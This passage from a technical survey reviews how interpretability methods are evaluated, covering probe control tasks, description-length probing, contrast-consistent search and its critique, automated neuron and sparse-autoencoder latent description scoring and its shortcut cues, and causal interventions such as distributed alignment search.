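| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompt is the worst of the three methods by selectivity, since it learned 74.48% of the random tags. But it is the best by the random-weights test, because on an untrained network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on the random tags measures only the probe's own learning. That accuracy fell for all three methods when the network's weights were random, so it also depends on the activations, presumably because training makes it easier to tell which word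 an activation belongs to.

Selectivity thus depends on both the probe and the activations. Hewitt and Liang had in effect relied on this when they compared layers, so the finding undermines their description of control tasks more than their comparisons. It doesn't fully vindicate the prompt either. A prompt acts through the network's own layers, and a random network may give it nothing useful to steer. In that case, a score of 13% would be weak evidence of how much a prompt can learn by itself on a trained model. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation and acknowledge that their method still has parameters to train.

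*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints. For two syntactic properties, the length of a grammatical dependency and its depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because word identity, which determines the random control labels, was easier to read linearly than syntax. These negative values do not mean that the models lacked the syntax. Selectivity rose steadily during training while the control scores hardly changed, so the rise reflects better decoding of the real property.

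### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov proposed a measure that directly accounts for ease of extraction. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make the message short. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also convey the probe. The total number of bits is the *description length* of the labels.

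One way to calculate it, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathop{\text{average}}_{w \text{ drawn from } \beta} \Big[ \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_i \mid x_i)} \Big].$$

The first term measures how far training has moved the distribution over weights, $\beta$, from a distribution $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. The second is the code length of the labels $y_i$ given the activations $x_i$.

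The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without any model, using $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Alice and the receiver then train the same probe on that batch, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. The faster the probe learns, the fewer bits the later batches take. With four possible labels, for example, the first ten labels take 20 bits. If the probe then gives the right label a probability of 0.9 each time, the next 990 labels take about 150 bits. At a probability of 0.5, they take 990 bits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes both codes and covers description-length probing.

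On ELMo's first contextual layer, Voita and Titov's probe had an accuracy of 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The method also pruned the probe's inputs and hidden units. Of the 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags and roughly 270 and 260 for the random ones. At the input layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags, 96.3% against 93.7%, but their code was longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings at that layer, but their code was never shorter.

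Part of this success comes from the choice of task, since a list of random labels has no description much shorter than the list itself. The comparison confirms that the measure detects memorisation, but it provides little information about ELMo. Voita and Titov's control with random weights is more informative. On a second data set, the online code for part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits from ELMo's input layer, 294 from a layer with random weights above it, and 192 from the trained layer. The trained layer made the tags easier to extract, but more than half of the reduction came from untrained layers mixing in the neighbouring words at random. Accuracy differed much less between the two layers, at 97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the random one. Neither measure shows whether ELMo uses the tags.

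### Probes trained without labels

A supervised probe needs correct labels, and for some properties nobody can supply them. The labels for a probe that detects what a model knows can only record what people know, or think they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements: $x^+$, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes", and $x^-$, "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations on both, and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe $p$, whose output stands for the probability that a statement is true, to minimise

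$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big).$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

The method is based on the premise that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it. Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, with answers calibrated so that each option came up half the time, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, but CCS's accuracy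 did not fall.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting knowledge. Their proof works for any yes-no property of questions, $h(q)$, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe is defined by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. For a question with an even number of letters, these probabilities are 1 and 0, so the first term of the loss is $[1 - (1 - 0)]^2 = 0$ and the second is $\min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$. For an odd number, they are 0 and 1, and both terms are again zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although it detects only whether the number of letters is even.

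A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to match any target property without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the target, each of its two probabilities is replaced by one minus its value. The result holds for a version of the loss whose second term treats 0 and 1 alike.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the proofs show only that such probes exist, not that they can be linear or that training would find them. Burns and colleagues' premise concerned features that models represent, and a model may not represent the number of letters in a form a linear probe can read. Experiments are needed to determine whether other features compete with truth in practice.

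In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Without the extra word, CCS and two standard clustering methods all separated positive from negative reviews. Adding the word reduced their accuracy on the reviews to 50%, which is chance. The clustering methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many CCS probes, some perfectly. How well a CCS probe separated the two words depended only on its random starting values.

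No real dataset is likely to contain such a feature, so the later experiments used more natural features. When the prompt stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may instead have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched. In another experiment, Alice gave no view on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice had, but stayed accurate on other topics. The clustering methods mostly still gave the right answer about companies.

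CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which ignores the consistency of truth. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation from Burns and colleagues' results that a principal-component method was 97–98% as effective as CCS. This suggests that most of CCS's accuracy came from the contrast pairs and little from the loss. The accuracy Burns and colleagues reported was real, but a low loss did not show that a probe had found knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up, identifies the hidden assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent difference left once the effect of the "Yes" and "No" endings is removed.

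The weakness matters most in the cases people wanted such a method for. A capable model probably represents what various groups of people believe, because this helps it predict their writing. Those beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions would not be enough.

### Controls in 2026

Many current probing studies report a control, but these controls vary greatly in strength. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of its training examples, and average accuracy on a three-way task drops to 0.332, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. This test would catch a leak between training and test data, but it shows almost nothing about the probe's flexibility. When each example has its own random label, memorising the labels doesn't help with new examples, so even an enormous probe would score at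 chance. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to pass because the same words recur in the test set with the same labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) cites their method but gives each question a fixed random answer from A to D, which is probably no stricter than shuffling unless questions recur in the test data.

Other controls measure what a probe could achieve without the trained model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that receives only short character sequences from the text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares its probes with ones that receive the words of the prompt, random numbers, or the activations of the same model before training. These comparisons come closer to answering Pimentel and colleagues' question of how much easier the trained model makes the extraction.

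Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to a problem where the obvious shortcut is position rather than word identity. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve questions step by step, and saved the activation at every token of the reasoning. They then patched each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if not. They trained a linear probe to predict this label. Averaged over 25 tasks, its AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

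Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out how far along it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls for this. The first gives every activation at a given position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that each position keeps its success rate but a probe can learn nothing beyond it. They define selectivity as the real probe's AUROC minus the control's:

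| Model | Real probe | Selectivity, random label per position | Selectivity, labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

In the second control the probes scored only 0.552 and 0.532, so differences in success rate between positions explain little of the result. The control is well chosen because the researchers had a specific reason to suspect this shortcut, but it does not rule out others. Shuffling within a position also mixes up the questions, so a probe that could detect easy questions, whose activations recover the answer more often, would still appear selective. A probe that detected tokens at which the reasoning had just stated the answer might also appear selective.

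The study also shows that a probe's weights may reveal little about the difference it detects. A classifier can give weight to some dimensions only to cancel noise in others. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared each probe's weight vector with the pattern of activation associated with its output. This pattern almost coincided with the difference between the average recovering and average failed activation. The median cosine similarity between weights and pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. To change the models' answers, they therefore used directions built from the averages, not from the probes.

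## Neuron descriptions graded by simulation, 2023 to 2026

A probe usually tests for a property that somebody chose in advance. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with individual neurons, without knowing what they responded to. A neuron here is one of the numbers computed inside an MLP block. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short English description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then help grade the descriptions.

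### Describe, simulate, correlate

To describe a neuron, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, picked the 20 on which the neuron was most active, and showed them to GPT-4 with the activation at each token. GPT-4 answered with a phrase such as "days of the week". To test the phrase, they gave it to a second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, which could not see the neuron's activations and had to predict them at each token of some texts. They then calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. This is the *simulation score*. If $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the score is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

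$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97 even though the simulator missed the weaker activation, because the strongest activations largely determine the score.

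Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random texts may contain no activity to predict. The published scores therefore use ten texts per neuron, five on which it is very active and five drawn at random. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. A later count found about 1,700 neurons with scores that high, or 0.6%. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description covers "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". It also said that most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting.

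The correlation stood in for a more expensive test. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe this test as the method's gold standard. The researcher overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, lets GPT-2 XL run on, and measures how far its next-token probabilities move:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output when predictions replace the neuron}}{\text{change in output when its average replaces it}}$$

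A description scores 1 if the predictions work as well as the real activations and 0 if they work no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead, which they found was a reasonable proxy for this score.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers also looked for directions, weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, that would be easier to describe. GPT-4 described a direction and simulated its activations, and an optimiser then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of these directions may well represent a single concept. But the search optimised the same score used to measure its success, so the result should be checked with a test that wasn't used in the search.

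Another concern was that GPT-4 might phrase descriptions in ways that helped another copy of GPT-4 but meant little to human readers. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues checked for this by confirming that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions. The concern is greater for later methods that train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild it from the description.

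### An audit of the highest-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random sample of 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They read each one as a claim that the neuron is active on text that fits the description and on nothing else. To look for false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To look for omissions, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit. They checked the material by hand and removed ambiguous sentences.

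Precision, the share of phrases fitting the description that activated the neuron, was 0.64. Recall, the share of the neuron's activations that the description covered, was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Descriptions borrowed from randomly chosen neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real ones carried information, but they were often wrong. A neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron that GPT-4 had matched to reflexive pronouns responded to "themselves" but not to "herself".

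Within this sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow weakens any correlation, so the result is limited evidence against the score. The audit also counted every activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only to cover the strongest ones, which may explain some of the missing recall. The low precision is harder to explain this way, because the neuron wasn't active at all on more than a third of the phrases that fit its description.

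Huang and colleagues explain with an example how such a description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "year 2000 and 2001". The five top-activating texts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. The error can come to light only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share $n$ of all texts contains it, the probability of this is

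$$1 - (1 - n)^5.$$

When $n$ is 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the false description could get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, even though its precision is only 0.50 when half the test phrases contain "2001". It would take about 693 random texts to have an even chance of catching the error. The calculation leaves out the top-activating texts, where "2001" may well appear near "2000", so people might catch this error more often. The calculation is more accurate for pairs of words that rarely occur together.

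Random texts can also miss what a description leaves out. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a unit that activates on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A uniform random sample will probably contain neither, in which case it can't test any description of the unit.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, patching in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The actual tasks included changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they patched a growing share of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose descriptions scored highest for the relevant concept. On most tasks, these neurons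 had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. They beat random neurons only for numbers, and even then had much less effect than neurons selected by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words. On no task did they find a single neuron that changed the answer when patched.

The poor result is consistent with OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had said that the descriptions cover only what a neuron responds to, and that a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that a capital letter comes next or counting sentences. The result also partly reflects the choice of unit, since patching all the MLP neurons did change the answers. It is still a strong reason not to use these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit.

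Some descriptions are also too vague to check. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is a broad category followed by a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which makes it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark.

### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 many researchers had moved from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things but are far more numerous. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own method using Meta's Llama 3.1.

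Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) also changed the test in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Less than 0.01% of contexts activate a typical latent, so they argued that a description should mainly tell the reader when the latent is active, and that the strength of the activation matters less. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and five excerpts, and predicts which ones activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether those are the tokens the description refers to. If the description concerns positions in American football, the model should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about".

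Fuzzing and detection catch different errors. A description that names the right words but ignores the context they need can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. For each latent, Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts that activated it, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 100 that did not. They found that descriptions written from the strongest examples alone did badly on weaker ones, which a test on only the strongest examples would not have shown. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

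All three scores measure only whether a description predicts activity. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Google's Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although no simple pattern in the input explains when it is active. They therefore devised another score for descriptions of a latent's effect on the output. Across latents, this score correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing, so a low fuzzing score may mean only that the description covered what activates the latent instead of its effect on the output.

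Researchers often read more into these scores than they justify. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of the descriptions are faithful. If the test items are evenly balanced, an accuracy of 0.75 is only halfway between chance and a perfect score. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses simulation, and measures a description's faithfulness by the correlation between simulated and real activations.

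### Metrics that reward broad descriptions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, adapted the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks to descriptions. They started with units whose correct description they knew, or could closely approximate, and with labels recording which inputs fit it. They then spoiled the labels in two ways. Erasing half of the positive labels at random imitates a description that is too narrow, and doubling their number with false ones imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. These are the shares of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over vision and language models:

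| Metric | Fell when labels were missing (%) | Fell when false labels were added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66 | 0.00 |
| Precision | 45.73 | 99.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.65 | 53.67 |
| F1 | 93.68 | 99.82 |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.41 | 99.92 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.83 | 60.26 |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both checks, among them F1 and correlation. But correlation passed only on inputs drawn uniformly at random. With the mixture that Bills and colleagues used, half top-activating and half random, it often failed to penalise overly broad descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that oversampling the most active inputs makes correlation behave like recall, and that this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for descriptions with high simulation scores. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most evaluations check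 only whether a description matches a neuron's top-activating inputs, which measures only recall.

The result for balanced accuracy matters for detection and fuzzing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating items that the scorer accepts and the share of other items that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a latent is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and its description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the description's predictions of activity are wrong, and its F1 is 0.67. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.9995, because the 10 false predictions are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive texts. Testing on equal numbers of activating and random excerpts has the same weakness, because the random excerpts will almost never include an inactive text that fits the description. Paulo and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of non-activating examples needed more work.

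### Scoring the items without a description

The way researchers cut and mark the excerpts can also reveal the answer, a different weakness that Xupeng Chen examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026). The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of latents and the results of tests on them. Chen took 500 random latents from GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly all of these runs.

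The software cut each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In 91.3% of them, the peak was therefore on the ninth token, in the centre, and the marks almost always included that token. In the non-activating excerpts, the software placed the marks with a random-number generator that it reset to the same seed each time, so they kept falling on the same positions and almost never on the centre. The rule "yes if the centre token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read the descriptions.

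Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the current code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. The result depends partly on that inference. If the marks on the non-activating excerpts had instead been placed at random, the centre rule's expected score would be 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969 regardless of their positions. The software put an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating excerpts and 1.9 on activating ones, because it used a looser definition of an active token when choosing how many to place.

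Other versions of delphi, EleutherAI's software for these tests, had other cues. Newer runs on Google's Gemma 2 2B used longer excerpts without a centred peak, and the centre rule's score fell to 0.552. Counting marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version marks one fixed position in every non-activating excerpt, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978. Delphi also tested each latent on 50 excerpts, 10 of which it had already shown to the model writing the description.

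Chen proved a limit on rules that use only the marks. None can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + TV),$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks on activating excerpts differ in distribution from those on the rest. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same, in which case every such rule scores 0.5, and 1 when they never overlap.

Simulation scores have a similar problem even without marked tokens, because a moderate score requires no knowledge of which tokens activate the neuron. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. A rule that predicts the same activity on every token of those five texts, and none elsewhere, had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 could not have used this rule, because it never saw the order of the texts.

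To separate the two kinds of success, Chen split the correlation into a part within texts and a part between them:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat{B}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each text's average, so it measures whether the simulator puts the activity on the right tokens within a text. The correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages is $r_b$, which measures whether the simulator predicts more activity in the right texts. $B$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between texts, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions.

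If a simulator predicts one constant value for each text, all the variance in its predictions lies between texts. Then $\hat{B} = 1$, the first term disappears, and the score is $r_b\sqrt{B}$. Such a simulator can reach $\sqrt{B}$ by ranking and spacing the texts perfectly. On OpenAI's data, $\sqrt{B}$ averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. The between-text term contributed 0.027 of this difference and the within-text term 0.010, so most of the improvement reflects better guesses about which texts activate a neuron.

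### Evidence that scorers read the descriptions

A rule that ignores the description can outscore a language model on a test even if the model didn't use that rule. The fuzzing scorers would have scored well above 0.838 if they had relied fully on the centre token. Chen also checked the items on which this cue pointed to the wrong answer, and each of the three scorers got 14 or 15 of its 16 such items right. This result rests on few items and depends on the reconstructed marks. The scorers may also have used the number of marks as a cue, because they tended to do better on latents where counting marks worked better.

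Chen found more convincing evidence with new excerpts, 64-token pieces cut from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Jev simulated 49 latents on these excerpts. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while always predicting activity at the best position gave 0.015. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from variation within texts, so Jev was mostly identifying the right tokens. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. At least some descriptions therefore contain accurate information about when their latents are active.

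The cues may still have inflated the published numbers. Jev had averaged 0.478 for the same 49 latents on the stored excerpts, and 44 of the latents scored lower on the new excerpts. But the new excerpts were also longer and included more text that did not activate the latent, so the cue may not account for the whole drop. The ranking of the latents changed much less. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.732, and a preregistered test did not show that the cue had reordered the latents.

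Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small model to predict activity on the stored excerpts, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on latents it had not seen. An identical model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On the natural excerpts, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193. A scorer trained this way can do well while making little use of the descriptions it is supposed to grade.

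### How pipeline choices move the scores

In July 2026 van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a latent would get the same score if another researcher repeated the test. They used latents from two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one choice at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation,

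$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within a latent}},$$

where the variance within a latent is how much its score changes from one condition to another. A value near 1 means that the score mostly reflects the latent, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The pairs below give Pythia first and Apertus second:

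| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation scores showed almost no agreement about which latents had good descriptions when new examples were drawn from the same texts. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection scores were the most stable overall. Paraphrasing a description was enough to change its fuzzing score, which suggests that the score depends on wording as well as meaning.

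These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did, on every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. A difference in scores measured on one collection of texts with one draw of examples is therefore weak evidence that one type of autoencoder is easier to interpret than another, though researchers often use such scores to argue this. Descriptions can also score well on networks with random weights.

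Not all of the disagreement is error, since a latent that responds to program code may deserve a high score on a collection of code and a low one on Wikipedia. The ICC also falls when the latents in a sample are about equally easy to describe, even if the measurement is fairly precise. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model, one layer of each network and at most 267 latents per condition. Chen's data were more favourable, with a split-half agreement of about 0.9 on the ranking of latents, perhaps because Chen kept each description fixed while changing the excerpts.

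Average scores varied less than individual ones. Mean detection scores on Pythia, for instance, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections. But an average normally weights every latent equally, although some contribute far more to the activations than others. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that in the median one, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. In some autoencoders, the top ten supplied more than 30%. The latents that contributed most were also systematically harder to interpret, so an autoencoder can have a good average score even though its descriptions are least reliable for the latents that appear most prominently in an analysis.

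## Interventions on directions inside the model, 2023 to 2025

Probe accuracies and simulation scores measure correlation, so they don't show whether the model uses what they detect. Intervening on the model seemed to avoid this problem, because if overwriting one quantity inside a network makes the network answer as though the input had been different, that quantity can affect the answer.

This reasoning is fairly safe when researchers choose in advance which quantity to overwrite. By 2023, however, they were using optimisers to find that quantity, and they optimised for the same change in output that they then reported as evidence.

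### Swapping a variable of a proposed algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, based their search on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a complicated system. An algorithm accurately summarises a network if each of its internal variables corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part affects the network's output exactly as changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

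The test is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher runs the network on a base input, overwrites the chosen part with its value from a source input, and compares the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps in which the two agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tried}}.$$

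In the main task, the model receives two pairs of objects and must answer "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "false" otherwise. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). One natural algorithm first checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. For the base input (A, B, C, D), both pairs are unequal, so the answer is "true". Replacing the first result with the one from (E, E, F, G), where the first pair is equal, should change the answer to "false".

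The difficulty lies in finding the part to swap, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that decides whether $p$ and $q$ are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The network is always right. Suppose a researcher guesses that $h_1$ stands for $p$. The input (0, 1) gives $h = (-0.34, 0.94)$ and the input (1, 1) gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. Moving $h_1$ from the second run into the first should make both inputs true, but the sum is only $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, and the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees produces two new coordinates that equal $p$ and $q$ exactly, and swapping the first of those works every time.

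*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation by training. With the network's weights fixed, an optimiser adjusts a rotation matrix to maximise how often swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the output the algorithm predicts. On the equality task, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. A search over groups of whole neurons scored 0.60 at best. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance, at 0.50. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

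Even a perfect IIA did not establish what a network represents. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a part of layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". A further search split that part into two pieces that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The layer apparently held the identities of both words, and a later layer could still compute the relation from them. The same kind of split failed on the equality task, with an IIA of 0.51, which is better evidence that the smaller network had computed the relation itself.

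### A direction made of two unrelated parts

The simplest case swaps a single direction. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a vector of length one, and let $p_A = \mathbf{v} \cdot \text{act}_A$ be how far the activation on input A extends along it. *Subspace patching* from A into B gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Everything at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ keeps its value from B. With several directions, the formula does the same for each.

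This patch can change the output only if the two inputs differ along $\mathbf{v}$ and a push along $\mathbf{v}$ can move the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can have both properties even if the model doesn't use it to carry the concept, because each property can come from a different component of the direction.

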